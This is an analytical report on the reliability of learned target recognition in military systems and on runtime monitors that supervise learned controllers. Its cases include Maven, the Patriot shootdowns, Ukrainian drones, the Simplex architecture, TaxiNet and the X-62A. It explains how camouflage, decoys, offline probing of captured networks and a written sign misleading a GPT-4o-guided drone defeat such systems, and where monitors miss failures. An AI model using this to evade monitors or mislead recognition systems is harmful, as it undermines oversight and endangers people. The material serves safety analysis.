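Armed forces use learned components to find targets in images from drones, satellites and radar. In most current systems, the software marks an object and a person decides whether to attack it. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Both kinds of system depend on recognising objects correctly. Armed forces publish few test results, so most public evidence comes from officials' remarks, press reports and academic work on open data.

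### Measured performance

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He was more worried by the program's stated confidence of 90 percent than by its low accuracy. An analyst would have looked again if the stated confidence had been 25 percent.

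*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", which makes the result sound broader than it was. Simpson described a trial in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his remarks do not show how much each change mattered.

In a newer experiment, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish 40 kinds of civilian vehicle in radar images. Each network had the same number of training images, and only the radar's downward viewing angle varied. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on new images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Guessing would score 2.5 percent.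 The 26 percent figure is close to Simpson's, but this is partly coincidence, since the objects and sensors were different. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

Shaya also found that a radar classifier relied on the background, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network still identified 63 percent of the vehicles. Accuracy on complete images fell from 96.8 to 22.8 percent when the test images came from new places. Hiding the background raised it to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 percent.

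The same weakness undermines MSTAR, the field's best-known benchmark, which consists of radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks score about 99 percent on it, but Shaya's network scored 73 percent with the vehicles removed from the images. A supplier that quotes 99 percent on MSTAR has therefore shown very little about how well its network would recognise vehicles in a new place.

The best-known figures for a system in service concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone video. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, in Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown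 off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven.

These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that advanced AI can sift large datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". That may well be true now, at least for clear images. Testing the claim against the 2024 figures would require accuracy data broken down by weather and target type, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published.

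Planning software has a similar gap between speed and quality. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, an algorithm produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while a human took 16 minutes. But some of the algorithm's plans were unworkable; for example, some proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the general who described the experiment concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Neither article specifies whether the algorithm was learned.

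### Why war makes distribution shift worse

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military image collections are often small and secret, with little variety. A military can't photograph another country's missile launchers as easily as a carmaker can photograph pedestrians. Yet *Point, click, destroy* reports that training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and that only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were selected for use in Ukraine.

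Developers try to fill the gap with simulated images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews earlier attempts with radar. A standard network trained only on simulated images reached 65 percent on real ones. Combinations of more elaborate methods reached almost 95 percent, but the result dropped to 66 percent when other researchers made the conditions slightly less favourable.

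Adding training images of familiar vehicles can make new ones harder to recognise. Suppose a developer has pictures of most vehicles from every angle but only a few side views of a new one, which in a war might belong to an ally or an aid agency. Shaya tested a version of this with a 45-degree gap between training and test angles. Accuracy was 22.4 percent when no vehicle had training images from the test angle. When most vehicles had them, accuracy on the rest fell to 9.0 percent, and the network assigned most of their images to vehicles it had been trained on from that angle.

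Enemies adapt to better target recognition, unlike natural obstacles such as fog. Armies paint and cover their vehicles, build decoys and watch which ones get hit. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Enemies could also use adversarial examples, but nets and plywood tanks are cheaper.

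Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, argues that the technology is mature and that institutions hold it back. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, makes a good case for this in tasks such as noticing changes at a base. Analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, but targeting may require telling one type of tank from another. Pierson accepts that models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly become obsolete for this task as enemies modify equipment and practise deception. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures can prevent them from updating a model.

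Retraining also requires someone to find out which of the system's answers were wrong. Waymo can watch the video of a car passing a school bus, but often nobody can inspect what a missile hit in an air strike behind enemy lines. A strike on the wrong target may therefore be recorded as a success.

### One real target among 1,000 objects

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, one of which is a real target. The detector flags 95 percent of real targets and 5 percent of everything else. On average it flags 0.95 real targets and about 50 harmless objects, so only about 1 alert in 50 is real. A commander who hears that the system is "95 percent accurate" could easily assume that 95 percent of its alerts are correct.

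Even after human review, most of the remaining alerts can be false. Suppose an analyst rejects 90 percent of the false alerts and keeps 90 percent of the real ones. On average, about 5 false alerts and 0.86 real ones remain, so about six in seven of the remaining alerts are false. To make half of the original alerts real, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

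The same detector's alerts are much more reliable over an armoured column. If 200 of the 1,000 objects are targets, it flags 190 of them and 40 others, so 83 percent of its alerts are correct. A test on a range full of tanks therefore greatly overstates how reliable its alerts would be over a town. This may partly explain Maven's poor start. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time.

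An analyst also needs time to review each target. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of the project, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 20 people shared the work over a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and less than three for 5,000. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly approving the algorithm's conclusions ("Accept. Accept. Accept.").

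### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Weapons misidentified targets long before they contained learned components. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot classified objects using rules that engineers had written, so the shootdowns are a baseline for what can go wrong without machine learning.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad. The battery also received no reply to its radio request for identification, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired,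 killing both men in the Tornado.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew meant only to make their launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without a further command. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a chance to hold fire, whereas this crew did not realise that the system would fire on its own.

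A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects would be hostile. But during the campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot defended. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone.

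Automatic mode is useful because a ballistic missile may leave the crew too little time to decide whether to fire. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles. Switching automatic mode off would have protected the F/A-18, at some risk to the troops on the ground.

A learned classifier might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile more reliably than the written criteria did. But investigators could read those criteria and identify the one that was too broad. If a neural network had made the error, they would have had the recorded radar data and the wrong classification, but no written rule to correct.

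Later studies of air defence predict that learned components will add to these problems. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes et al., 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, analyses hypothetical engagements, including one in which poor training data lead a ship's defences to attack something that is not hostile. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), by the study's adviser, lists both operators who trust the software too much and operators who ignore it. To fix both problems, a designer has to make the software more persuasive only when it is more likely to be right, which Simpson's program failed to do.

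### Drone boats and attack drones

Several recent failures of autonomous boats look more like ordinary software trouble than faulty recognition, and there is no public evidence that a learned component was at fault. In a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters, which reported both incidents in August 2025, attributed the programme's setbacks to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.

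The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from the defence company Anduril had stopped responding to commands in another Navy exercise and sat idle. They had apparently gone into a fail-safe mode. Again, the reported fault involved commands rather than target recognition. Stopped boats can block a channel, as stopped Waymo cars can block streets, and in combat they become easy targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing.

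Ukraine's attack drones contain learned components. In a typical design, a pilot chooses the target and the software follows it for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. This kind of autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Developers have extended the distance at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat.

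Reports disagree about how well target recognition works. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes that the software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, while Matviyuk, who builds such drones, finds that the software fails against camouflage more often than not. Both may be right about different drones at different times, since CSIS adds that the models need constant new data from the battlefield. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that the drones could not reliably hit moving targets. A developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the present stage "task-level autonomy", in which software handles tracking or the final approach but not the whole mission.

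When such a drone misses, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the tracker lost the target, the enemy jammed another system, or a motor failed. Matviyuk's company and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike.

### A correct detection and the wrong target

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it that killed two men. A third man, Barakat, lost an arm and said that all three were farm workers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, bases this account on Manson's book and earlier reporting by NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released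 the results of a second review.

If his account is true, the learned component still worked as intended, because it detected a vehicle that was there. The image did not show what the people inside were doing there, which determined whether they were fighters. A higher detection rate would not have helped them, since they would have been safer if the software had missed the vehicle.

Shabibi found no evidence that Project Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Minimum civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

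These numbers do not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. Kraus also reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, so nobody was using it for some of the "after" period. The figures are evidence against the claim that the software made strikes visibly safer for civilians, but even that comparison is uncertain because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

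Old data can cause a targeting system to select the wrong target without any error in recognition. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had based the coordinates on intelligence that predated the school. Air Force Times reports that former officials blamed humans, not AI. In March, members of Congress were still waiting for the Pentagon to say whether Maven had been involved.

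On the available evidence, Minab was not a failure of a learned component, but it matters here because Maven sped up targeting. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before. An outdated database entry is far more dangerous when planners use it within hours than when someone has a week to check it. The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its civilian protection staff. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

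### How the consequences differ from civil accidents

A car's braking system can act as a last defence when recognition fails, because the car is meant to avoid hitting people. A missile is meant to hit its target, so it has no equivalent defence once it has accepted a wrong one, and every other part that works properly makes the outcome worse.

Weapons also come in large identical batches. Waymo's cars entered the same closed lane one after another, and a thousand drones with the same network would make the same mistake about the same kind of tractor. Waymo could call its cars back, but a commander may have no radio contact with drones flying through jamming. An enemy who finds one decoy that works can put copies of it on every building.

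Commanders can misuse such a system by changing the threshold score at which it reports a target. Suppose that in the earlier example a commander under pressure to find more targets lowers the threshold, raising detection from 95 to 99 percent and false alarms from 5 to 20 percent. Only about 1 alert in 200 would then be real. The software would be unchanged, and any certificate from its testers would still be accurate for the old threshold.

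In April 2024, the magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a machine-learning system that they said rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that the number of people it marked depended on where the army set the cut-off, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

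An enemy can capture a weapon that fails to explode. If its neural network is intact, engineers can test camouflage against it in private until they find some that works, which is much easier than testing against a system they cannot open. They can also copy the weapon. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed its own version.

The most serious difference is that an error can draw a response from another state. The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, and because both sides were American, they could resolve the mistake quickly. Suppose instead that two rival navies have armed drone boats in the same strait, programmed to return fire. One boat misidentifies a flare as a missile launch and shoots. If the boats exchange fire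 every two seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, there could be 15 exchanges before anyone intervenes. The government whose boat fired first would then have to persuade the other that it was an accident, without being able to explain why the network misidentified the flare.

Unmanned machines could also make escalation less likely, because losing one is easier to tolerate than losing a crew. When Iran shot down an unmanned US surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the expected 150 deaths would have been disproportionate. That restraint depended on having time to reconsider, so it would not help with boats that fire back on their own.

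### The case for and against

The best argument for learned targeting is that people also make targeting mistakes. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed 10 civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if AI had reached military drone feeds sooner. Analysts who watch video for 16 hours get tired and miss things. During one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A drone that steers itself for the last kilometre can also hit a tank with a small charge where an army might otherwise shell the whole field, and its operator can stay farther from the enemy.

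Speed can also protect people, particularly against incoming missiles, and it reduces the number of staff needed. According to CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Such savings are useful to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. A country that refuses these weapons may also face an enemy that has them.

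The benefits to civilians depend on whether armed forces use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the US campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. To protect civilians, a program trained to find vehicles must also be trained and tested to notice children, ambulances or a family getting into a car. The public figures for Maven measure how well it identifies objects, but include no separate result for recognising civilians who should not be attacked.

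Critics of autonomous weapons also argue that the law requires judgements that no detector makes. Soldiers may not attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Engineers can no more define surrender as a condition on pixel values than they can define a pedestrian that way, and there are fewer examples of surrender to train on. A person may also make this mistake, but can be tried in court. Air Force Times reports that Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director for US forces in the Middle East, insists that a commander will always be responsible. That principle is harder to apply when the commander approved the weapon months earlier and had no reason to expect the failure.

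The case for autonomous weapons is convincing for defense against incoming missiles. It is fairly good for attacks on warships or radars far from civilians, where most objects are targets and the enemy cannot easily hide among harmless ones. It is weak for weapons that select people as targets in a town, where targets are rare and hard to identify by appearance, and where the evidence on how recognition systems perform under changed conditions is worst.

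### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon has deliberately left "appropriate" to depend on the weapon and the situation.

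Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. If machine learning changes how a weapon in service behaves, the weapon must go through testing again. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

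The senior review does not cover supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack, which is roughly Patriot's role, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. It also does not apply when an operator selects the target, even if software found the target and put it at the top of a list. The weapon therefore stays outside the category that gets the closest scrutiny when an officer presses "Accept" after three seconds. For systems like Maven, this is the directive's biggest gap. A minimum standard for the operator's time and information would do more to close it than a stricter definition of autonomy.

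The directive remained in force in early 2026, when OpenAI published language from its Pentagon contract that cited the 2023 version. The demand for speed puts pressure on the directive, because testing against an adaptive enemy is slow and testers have to repeat some of it whenever the enemy changes tactics. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats speed and integration into operations as decisive, and its budget request for 2027 includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

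### The UN talks

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations, and three, including Russia, voted against.

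Kraus noted in July 2026 that more than a decade of effort had not produced even an agreed definition of autonomy. The difficulty is partly technical. A definition that covers any weapon able to pick its own target would include Patriot in automatic mode, which many countries rely on, while one limited to weapons without any human involvement would exclude almost everything in use. A ban would also be hard to verify, because whether a drone needs permission to attack can depend on a software setting that an inspector cannot see from outside.

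### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 reliability became an issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's language model Claude had powered Maven's text functions, such as answering analysts' questions and helping to rank targets. In renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results by the time CSIS described the dispute.

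Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might prove important for national defence, but that the best current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies, not the supplier, should determine how it uses a product.

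Neither side published an error rate for a language model choosing targets. In experiments by Burbano and colleagues, a written sign sent a drone guided by GPT-4o to the wrong roof, which supports Amodei's caution to some extent. But GPT-4o was an older model from another company, and the drone's task was to land rather than to attack a target.

The Pentagon has a fair point that a private company should not decide national defence policy. Still, a manufacturer that knows of a product's limits normally states them, and an aircraft maker would not sign a contract permitting any lawful speed. Directive 3000.09 would require evidence of reliability before anyone could use Claude in an autonomous weapon. However, the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract.

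## Conventional safeguards around a learned controller

Formal verification cannot yet prove a large perception network safe, and no realistic amount of test driving can show a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. Engineers can still use such a network if they limit the harm it can do. They do this mainly by letting the learned component act only while a simpler, trusted system could still recover from its mistakes.

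### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers originally used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has four parts:

- a high-performance controller, here the learned one, which nobody has proved safe
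- a backup controller, simple enough to verify, which may do nothing except brake
- a runtime monitor that watches the state of the system
- a switching rule that determines when the backup takes over

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a conventional safeguard around a learned controller to a driving instructor in a car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can let the learner drive until waiting any longer would leave too little room to correct a mistake.

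Engineers use "recoverable" states to define when the monitor should switch to the backup controller. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. The monitor checks only at intervals, so designers add a margin for how far the system could move before the next check (*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2020). Once the system is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the learned controller (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025).

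The proof of safety doesn't depend on the neural network, so the system would stay safe even if the network output random commands, as long as the other parts worked. In principle, developers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes this as one aim of ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft with complex software.

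Some designers verify the backup controller in advance, while others check its proposed path at each step and keep the last path that passed, so that the system always has a safe one to follow (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

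### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (45 mph), its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and it then slows at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore brake when the free distance ahead falls to 50 metres, whatever the learned controller is doing. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the threshold must be 52 metres.

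The switching rule depends on how well the designers know what the backup can recover from. On a wet road where the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres to stop. If it starts to react at 50 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of the states from which the backup can recover as the limit on any safe switching rule.

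The rule also depends on the distance measurement. Suppose a learned detector supplies the distance and first reports an obstacle when it is 30 metres away. The monitor reacts at once, but the car travels 10 metres during the delay and brakes for the remaining 20, so it hits the obstacle at 14 metres per second (32 mph). If the detector misses the obstacle, the monitor never brakes. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the detector, because the designers have moved the unproven component from the controller into the monitor.

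### A monitor with its own detector

One remedy is to give the monitor a conventional detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design that groups lidar points into objects using geometry instead of learning. Researchers derived a formula showing that this method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

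The formula implies a speed limit. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres (invented values). The detector is then certain to find an object 0.6 metres tall at 50 metres, so the car in the example can drive at 20 metres per second and still stop in time. The detector is certain to find an object 0.3 metres tall only within 20 metres, so the car has to stay below about 12 metres per second to be sure of stopping for one.

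Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. They recorded a learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle in the lane, as if the network had missed it. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a monitor, but stopped every time with the conventional monitor.

They then moved the obstacle into the next lane, where it posed no danger. The car completed all ten routes without a monitor but only one with it, because the monitor stopped the car for anything nearby. An improved version takes lane markings from the learned network and eases off the throttle instead of braking for objects in the next lane. With this version, the car completed seven routes, in about 15 seconds each instead of 10.5.

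The improved monitor relies on the network's lane detection. Bansal and colleagues reasonably argue that a car that misreads its lane is unsafe anyway. They accept that the risk is higher than with the strict monitor if lane and obstacle detection fail together. They treat the two functions as independent, but in the experiment one network performed both using the same sensors, so a common-cause failure could plausibly occur.

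The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It doesn't cover a person pushing a bicycle across the road, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe.

### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. From each image taken by a camera on the right wing, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. A hand-written controller converts these two numbers into a steering angle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers.

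*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of TaxiNet in a flight simulator without a monitor. The tests varied the weather, the time of day and the starting position, which was up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of about 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 percent.

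The network performed badly in dim early-morning light and where another runway crossed. On clear afternoons its results fluctuated, and the researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the learned component had caused all the failures.

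Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions. Departures from the runway fell to 0.6 percent, but the aircraft still missed the requirement in 17 percent of runs, and the network still made errors at the crossing runway.

Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, describes a set of monitors for this kind of network. Three estimate the aircraft's position without machine learning, using GPS, conventional image processing and accelerometers. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Engineers generated both the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

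In a demonstration, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then ran another, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases, but Cofer does not report how often they missed an error or stopped the aircraft needlessly. The team also chose the fault, and bad lighting doesn't affect GPS. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how well it handles unexpected faults.

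A monitor can be much less accurate than the component it checks. If GPS position estimates are wrong by up to 4 metres, GPS cannot replace a network that must keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of a line. A monitor can still use those estimates to stop the aircraft before it leaves a runway 30 metres wide.

A monitor that must learn to recognize failures does not have the same independence. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that flags images on which TaxiNet is likely to fail, so that a fallback can slow or stop the aircraft. Together, the detector and fallback protected the aircraft in cases where TaxiNet alone had steered it off the runway. But the detector was poor at predicting the failures that yellow lines caused on one test runway, because its training images included no runway with yellow lines.

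Boeing (2025) has since tested automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan with pilots monitoring. Its account gives no error rates and does not mention TaxiNet.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to fly under experimental control software. In late 2022 it began flying under learned agents from four teams, including Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (DARPA, 2023). The agents had learned air combat from "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, often coming within 2,000 feet of it.

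The Air Force added the agents without changing the aircraft's monitoring system, which dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that this system tracks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that every AI flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

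The pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. On early flights, they noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, a problem that simulation had not exposed. Shield AI (2025) reports that the pilots suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance and that engineers added it to the training. The early simulations also had no penalty for overstressing the airframe, so engineers added structural limits before live flights.

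Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and no takeovers by the pilots. By the 3/n rule, the true takeover rate could be as high as one flight in seven. This bound assumes the flights were alike, but the pilots switched between agents. Officials withheld the number of dogfights the X-62A won, and none of these accounts gives the number of safety trips. The flights are good evidence that a proven monitor lets people test unproven agents safely, which was their stated purpose, but weak evidence that the agents would be safe without it.

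Keeping an aircraft within its own limits does not prevent a collision with another aircraft. In an earlier test of autonomous flight on the same jet, an automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection (*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, 2022).

The X-62A still carries test pilots who can disengage the AI, including during tests of new missile-evasion software, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand combat drones that build on this work. A drone has no pilot on board to take over when a safety system disengages the AI, so it needs an automatic backup that can keep flying the aircraft.

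### Watching a detector for missed objects

Instruments can measure an aircraft's speed, acceleration and position, but no instrument can detect when a neural network has missed a pedestrian. Researchers therefore try to predict a network's errors from its internal activity.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built such a monitor for a lidar detector. It predicts whether the detector has missed any road user in the corridor up to 50 metres ahead. They tested it on 6,019 scans, and the detector had missed something in 15 percent of them. The table gives the monitor's false alarms at different settings.

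| Share of scans with a miss that the monitor flags | Share of good scans it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the 95 percent setting, only about 18 percent of the alarms were correct, so an alarm raised the probability of a missed object only slightly, from 15 to 18 percent. At 99 percent, every version Yatbaz and colleagues tried flagged more than nine in ten good scans. The detector's own confidence score did worse than chance, probably because scans with misses tended to contain more objects, some of which the detector found with high confidence. They tested one detector on one dataset, and they recommend their monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

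Monitors can do better in a narrower task. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that adjusts its alarm threshold as it gains experience. In simulation, it raised false alarms on 8 to 9 percent of successful runs, rising to between 19 and 37 percent when several conditions changed together. It flagged 94 percent of failing runs by their end when it updated its threshold only after successful runs, but only 29 percent when it updated after every run, presumably because it came to treat signs of failure as normal.

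Even a low false-alarm rate is intolerable in a monitor that checks often. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per 100,000 checks causes a needless stop about every 2.8 hours. Uber suppressed emergency braking because it feared such stops, and Tesla faces a similar choice in setting its camera degradation detector.

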